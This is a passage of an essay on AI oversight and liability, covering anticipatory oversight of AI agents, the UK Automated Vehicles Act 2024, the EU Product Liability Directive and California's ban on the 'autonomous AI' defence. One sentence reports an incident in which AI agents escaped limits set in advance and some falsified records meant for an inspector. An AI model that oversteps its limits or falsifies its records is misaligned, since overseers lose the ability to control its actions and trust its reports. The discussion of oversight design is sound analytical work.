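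Article 14 goes further than most of the policies Green criticised, since it requires effective oversight and identifies automation bias as a danger. But being aware of the bias doesn't remove it. Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. The Joint Research Centre's participants were making hiring and lending decisions, the kind that Article 14 will cover. A provider could give such people every ability listed in the article without preventing the discrimination. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for test results as evidence that oversight works.

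### Rules set before an agent starts

Choosing better decision points assumes that a system has them, but an AI agent may take dozens of small actions an hour, none of which looks important. Baum and colleagues imagine that the agent handling the research leader's correspondence also declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable because the time is taken or the request came late. After a week, most of the refusals have gone to students who needed supervision. The research leader might well have approved every refusal individually, even though she would never have approved that pattern.

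Their proposal of September 2026, *anticipatory oversight*, moves much of her work to before and after the agent acts. She first writes what they call a normative agenda, which contains:

- the purposes of the delegation, and which come first if they conflict
- the limits of what the agent may do, and with which tools and data
- the values and commitments it should consider when the rules don't settle a case
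- the conditions under which it must stop and ask her

The research leader's agenda might give students' requests priority over journalists', forbid the agent to send unpublished manuscripts outside the group, and require it to ask before declining the same student twice. The agent works within these terms, and at the end of the week she reviews what it did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. The agent still needs her approval for individual actions in the cases she has specified.

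Baum and colleagues connect this to the tracking condition. An agent can respond well to immediate reasons, such as a full calendar, and still neglect the person's broader commitments, such as looking after her students. A human assistant picks up many of those commitments from colleagues and conversation. The person can't assume that an agent will, so she has to state them.

The proposal also helps identify who is responsible for a failure. The failure is hers if she left students out of the agenda or never read the records, while the provider has to answer for it if the software couldn't represent her instructions or the agent ignored them. Even if she did everything properly, she may still owe an explanation under the idea of strict moral answerability discussed in connection with brain implants.

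Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14. It isn't clear who would have to carry it out, because a deployer who substantially modifies a system can acquire a provider's duties, and nobody yet knows whether writing an agenda counts as a substantial modification.

They also raise objections to their own proposal, including that it may create an *illusion of control*. A company could produce an impressive agenda and regular inspection reports without changing anything the agent does. They answer that empty oversight is easier to recognise when the agenda contains real reasons and the records allow someone to examine patterns, but they admit that this doesn't prevent it. The Hugging Face incident suggests how serious the problem is, since the agents escaped the limits OpenAI had set in advance and some of them falsified records that an inspector would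 have read.

The other objection concerns *moral luck*, which arises when people judge someone by results that depended partly on chance. Suppose two research leaders write identical agendas with the same omission. One leader's agent never meets a case where the omission matters, while the other's sends a confidential manuscript to a rival. Baum and colleagues reply that each leader is answerable for what her agent does, however it turns out, and that luck affects only whether her answer justifies her, excuses her or exposes her to blame. This is a fair account of what the two leaders owe, but in practice people will demand an explanation only from the one whose agent caused harm. Regular outside inspection would reduce this unfairness because it could find the omission in both agendas before either agent caused harm.

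Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument but no experiment, so it is unknown whether anticipatory oversight produces better outcomes than approving individual actions. One reason for caution is that people in the die-roll studies cheated most when they could set a broad goal and leave the details to a machine. A research leader who tells her agent to "protect my time" could similarly neglect her students without ever having to refuse one. An agenda is safer if it states what the agent may not do to achieve its goals, and if the people it affects can read it.

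## Laws that decide in advance who answers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't determine who compensates people when the overseer misses something. Some legislators have tried to settle that before an accident happens. Britain has named the responsible parties for self-driving cars, and the European Union has done the same for defective products, including software. California has taken a smaller step by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

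### Self-driving cars in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law in May of that year, covers vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" in particular places and conditions, without anyone watching the road in case they have to step in. McGee and Vasquez both had to watch the road, so the Act would not have protected either of them.

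Ministers must write safety principles for automated vehicles. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a public register will name the company for each vehicle, so an injured person won't have to work out which of several suppliers was in charge. Vehicles that travel without anyone on board who can take over also need a licensed operator to oversee them.

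In UK law, a person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is the *user-in-charge*. She is not criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so a court can still convict her of being drunk or unlicensed. If ministers withdraw the car's authorisation, she can keep the immunity while she is still relying on that authorisation.

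The immunity can end through a *transition demand*, which works like this:

1. The car signals that she must take control by the end of a set period.
2. During that period the car keeps driving itself, and she keeps her immunity.
3. If she takes control, she answers for her own driving. She doesn't answer for a danger the car had already created, provided that she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.
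4. If she hasn't taken control when the period ends, she loses the immunity, although the car must still deal safely with her failure to respond.

The Act requires a period long enough for the driver to prepare, but how long she needs will depend on what she was doing when the demand came. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. International rules for automated lane keeping generally allow at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself. With a ten-second limit, a driver who needed 20 seconds would become responsible for the car before she was ready to drive it, which could make her a moral crumple zone.

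Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, confirmed the insurance industry's role in compensating victims. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays for deaths, injuries and most damage to property, even if nobody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The car's insurance also covers mistakes by a human driver, so the victim can usually collect from the same insurer whether the car or the human was driving.

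The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault. It can also reclaim money from an owner who didn't install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

The 2018 insurance rules have been in force since 2021, but when Parliament passed the 2024 Act, the government hadn't yet recognised any car as self-driving and the user's immunity was not in force. The official text still marks some of the Act as "prospective". The government has said it aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, under separate permits.

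### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 but keeps liability strict. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day outside both sets of rules.

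Under the Directive, software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet as a service, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. E-books and bare source code don't count as products. The Directive also exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into something it sells, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for its defects.

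The 1985 rules suited products that stayed the same after sale. A manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen later. The new Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can send updates.

The European Union addressed products that learn in the Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This covers the financial side of the responsibility gap Matthias described. If an implant learns a harmful threshold, the company can owe compensation even if nobody there deserves blame.

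A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that the law requires. According to the recitals, a maker can't make a dangerous product safe by listing its dangers, and must allow for users who lose concentration. Both points would have helped the claimants in Benavides. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, such as a smoke alarm that stays silent. This could help a patient whose epilepsy implant misses a seizure, even though everyone knew it would miss some.

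A rule that the EU's Court of Justice adopted in 2015, in a case about pacemakers and defibrillators, may also help patients with implants. A court can treat a device as defective because others from the same production series were, so patients can claim the cost of replacing their device without waiting for it to fail.

### Proving a claim under the Directive

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents and present them in a form she can understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing.

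The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm

A product without legally required logging equipment breaks such a rule, so a company can't benefit by failing to record what its system did. The Law Commission's household robot, which injured an infant for reasons nobody could discover, would probably count as a case of obvious malfunction.

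The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If a claimant has received the company's evidence but the technology's complexity would still make proof excessively difficult, the court can also let her show only that a defect, or its causal link with the harm, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works to establish this difficulty. The lower standard matters most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, and less where the usual test is already the balance of probabilities.

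The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. Regulatory approval isn't a defence in itself, so the Directive has no equivalent of the protection Riegel gave American device makers.

The most important remaining defence covers *development risks*. A company isn't liable if it proves that nobody, not just the company itself, could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. A maker of learning systems is likely to argue that no science could have predicted what its product would learn. A claimant can answer that the defect was the product's freedom to learn something dangerous, which the maker knew about from the start. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the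 claimant, but courts haven't yet decided which argument is right.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. It excludes property used only for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't give rise to a claim by themselves. Only individuals can claim for harm they suffer. Hugging Face couldn't have used these rules against OpenAI, and a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory program couldn't use them to make a claim either.

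If a product defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and must try to recover the other person's share itself. The manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victim, but the victim's own carelessness can reduce the claim. In Benavides, by contrast, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages.

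### Countries that have adopted the rules

Each member state had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. The table uses the late-summer 2026 survey in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), except that Germany's position is updated to reflect the law it published in October.

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
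| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Early steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these countries have since made progress. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law in November, but it would not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

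An injured person can lose her claim if a state is late in putting the Directive into national law, because people generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as they can, or seek damages from the state for its delay.

National laws also differ. Finland excludes the development-risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden propose to help claimants even when their difficulties in proving a case aren't "excessive", and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows that. German judges will be able to order disclosure from suppliers and safety authorities as well as the defendant, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

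Northern Ireland must apply the Directive too, while the rest of the United Kingdom keeps its 1987 Act (Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products there as well. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027 (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

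The European Commission had proposed a second directive in September 2022, for claims that depend on fault. It would have applied to companies that use AI as well as those that make it, and to harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that the breach had caused the output.

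The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry groups had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary, and the Commission was trying to simplify European regulation. Axel Voss, who was guiding the proposal through the European Parliament, objected that withdrawing it would create legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies.

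The new product rules cover most physical injuries, so the argument that the proposal was unnecessary is fairly strong for cars and implants. It is weak for the rejected job applicant, who must use national law on discrimination or negligence, possibly without access to the program's records.

### California's ban on one defence

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as bill AB 316, has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was concerned about AI that had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)).

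Suppose a hotel in Sacramento lets an AI agent control the chemicals in its swimming pool. The agent releases far too much chlorine, and a guest's lungs are damaged. The hotel can't defend itself by saying the agent made the decision. It can still argue that a broken pump caused the release, that nobody could have foreseen the danger, or that the agent's developer was mainly at fault. After the bill was introduced, the Legislature added the clause that preserves these defences.

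Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban is certainly narrow. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court was already unlikely to let a defendant shift blame to one. The law may still help when a jury divides fault by percentage, because it makes clear that no share can go to a program, which can't pay.

The guest must still prove negligence or a defect, because AB 316 creates no new liability, unlike the bill that Hawley and Murphy have proposed in Congress. AB 316 also doesn't help a patient whose claim Riegel bars. A hotel can't defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That is close to the banned argument, and a jury may find it persuasive if the system learns.

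### One faulty update in a car and an implant

A manufacturer sends its self-driving cars an update that makes them misread red traffic lights in low winter sun. The next morning in Leeds, with the British scheme fully in force, one of them drives through a red light and kills a woman on the crossing. The man in the driving seat is reading a newspaper, and the car gives him no transition demand.

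The car's insurer pays the woman's family. The family has to prove that the car caused her death while driving itself, but not that the update was defective. If the insurer then sues the manufacturer under the 1987 Act, the manufacturer can argue that the car had no defect when it was sold. The insurer might have to prove negligence instead.

Prosecutors can't charge the man with careless driving. The government can fine the self-driving entity or suspend its authorisation. According to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*, criminal liability can follow if false safety information leads to death or serious injury. Prosecutors could also consider corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross breach of duty in which senior managers played a substantial part. If the company tested the update sensibly and told the truth about it,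 probably nobody committed a crime.

If the same accident happens in Cologne, the family can sue the manufacturer under the new German law. The court will probably presume a defect, since driving through a red light is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer can't excuse itself by saying the update came after the sale. The family could also claim from the car's insurer, because German law makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for most accidents. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so prosecutors would have to find an employee whose negligence caused the death.

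Now suppose the update is for an implanted defibrillator and changes how it distinguishes heartbeats from the electrical noise of a broken lead. A patient in Cologne develops ventricular fibrillation, the device classifies the signal as noise, and he dies. After a car accident, an insurer would have to pay first, but no insurer has that duty here, so his family must sue the manufacturer. If the stored recording clearly shows fibrillation, they have good evidence of an obvious malfunction. If experts disagree about the recording, the family may need the rule that helps claimants when technology is complex. The manufacturer can still try to prove that a shock would not have saved him.

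| | Car in Leeds | Car in Cologne | Defibrillator in Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the family | The car's insurer | The manufacturer or the car's insurer | The manufacturer |
| What they must prove | The car caused the death while driving itself | Against the manufacturer, a defect and causation, probably with the help of a presumption | A defect and causation, possibly with the help of a presumption |
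| Whom prosecutors might charge | The company, or managers who were grossly negligent | Negligent employees | Negligent employees, or a doctor who ignored a warning |

The two German cases assume that the product went on sale after 8 December 2026. For an older car or implant, the 1985 rules still apply unless the update changed it so much that the law treats it as a new product. An update that merely introduces an error probably doesn't change it that much. Many patients will therefore live for years with implants that the new rules don't cover.

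### Quick payment and its costs

The family in Leeds would probably receive money much sooner than the families in Benavides, whose verdict came more than six years after the crash. The Leeds family also wouldn't have to find an expert on traffic-light recognition. Companies benefit too, because they can estimate their liability and insure against it before selling anything. The advantage is smaller under the EU rules, since a manufacturer can still dispute the defect and rebut the presumptions.

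A common objection is that companies take less care if an insurer pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer in Leeds has paid £400,000. It has an even chance of recovering that from the manufacturer in court, each side would spend £250,000 on the case, and the loser must pay both sides' costs. On average the insurer would lose money by suing:

½ × £400,000 − ½ × £500,000 = −£50,000

The insurer would probably not sue, and car owners would bear the cost through their premiums. If the same update had killed 20 people, £8 million would be at stake and the insurers would almost certainly sue. The arrangement therefore deters widespread faults better than rare ones. Losing its authorisation would hurt a company more than any of these claims, but a regulator has to be willing to withdraw it, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

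The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a company strictly liable for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. It also has a reason to sell less of a dangerous product, whereas negligence law gives it no such reason once it has taken reasonable care. But this holds only if compensation reflects the real loss. German courts treat about €10,000 as a guideline for a close relative's grief, while the jury in Benavides valued two parents' losses at $59 million. A European manufacturer may therefore have too little reason to prevent deaths, even if it loses every case.

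An eight-person company might write software that classifies heart rhythms and sell it to a large defibrillator maker. The Directive lets the large company agree not to reclaim compensation from the small one. But a dead patient's family can still sue the small company directly for the full amount, and the Directive prohibits any cap on what it owes. The small company may have to buy expensive insurance or sell itself to a larger firm. Exempting small companies would be worse for patients, who can't choose which company wrote the software in their defibrillators.

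Uncertain rules add to these costs. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's new Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. At a meeting in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that differing national laws would increase the risk of litigation. Businesses have an interest in weaker presumptions, but the request is reasonable, and guidance would also help claimants.

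Quick payment can also leave people without an explanation. The insurer in Leeds needs to know only that the car was driving itself, so the family may never learn why it ignored the light. Britain's 2024 Act partly addresses this by providing for inspectors to investigate accidents in order to prevent others, rather than to assign blame. The EU Directive relies on disclosure in court, which a company can avoid by settling early, as Atomic Energy of Canada did with the first Therac-25 patient.

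None of these laws determines whether anyone deserves blame. It is fair to spare the man with the newspaper, because the government had told him he could stop watching the road. But a tired human driver who ran the same red light could have gone to prison. The woman's family may find it hard to accept that her death led only to an insurance payment and a fine, particularly if somebody at the company approved the update in a hurry.
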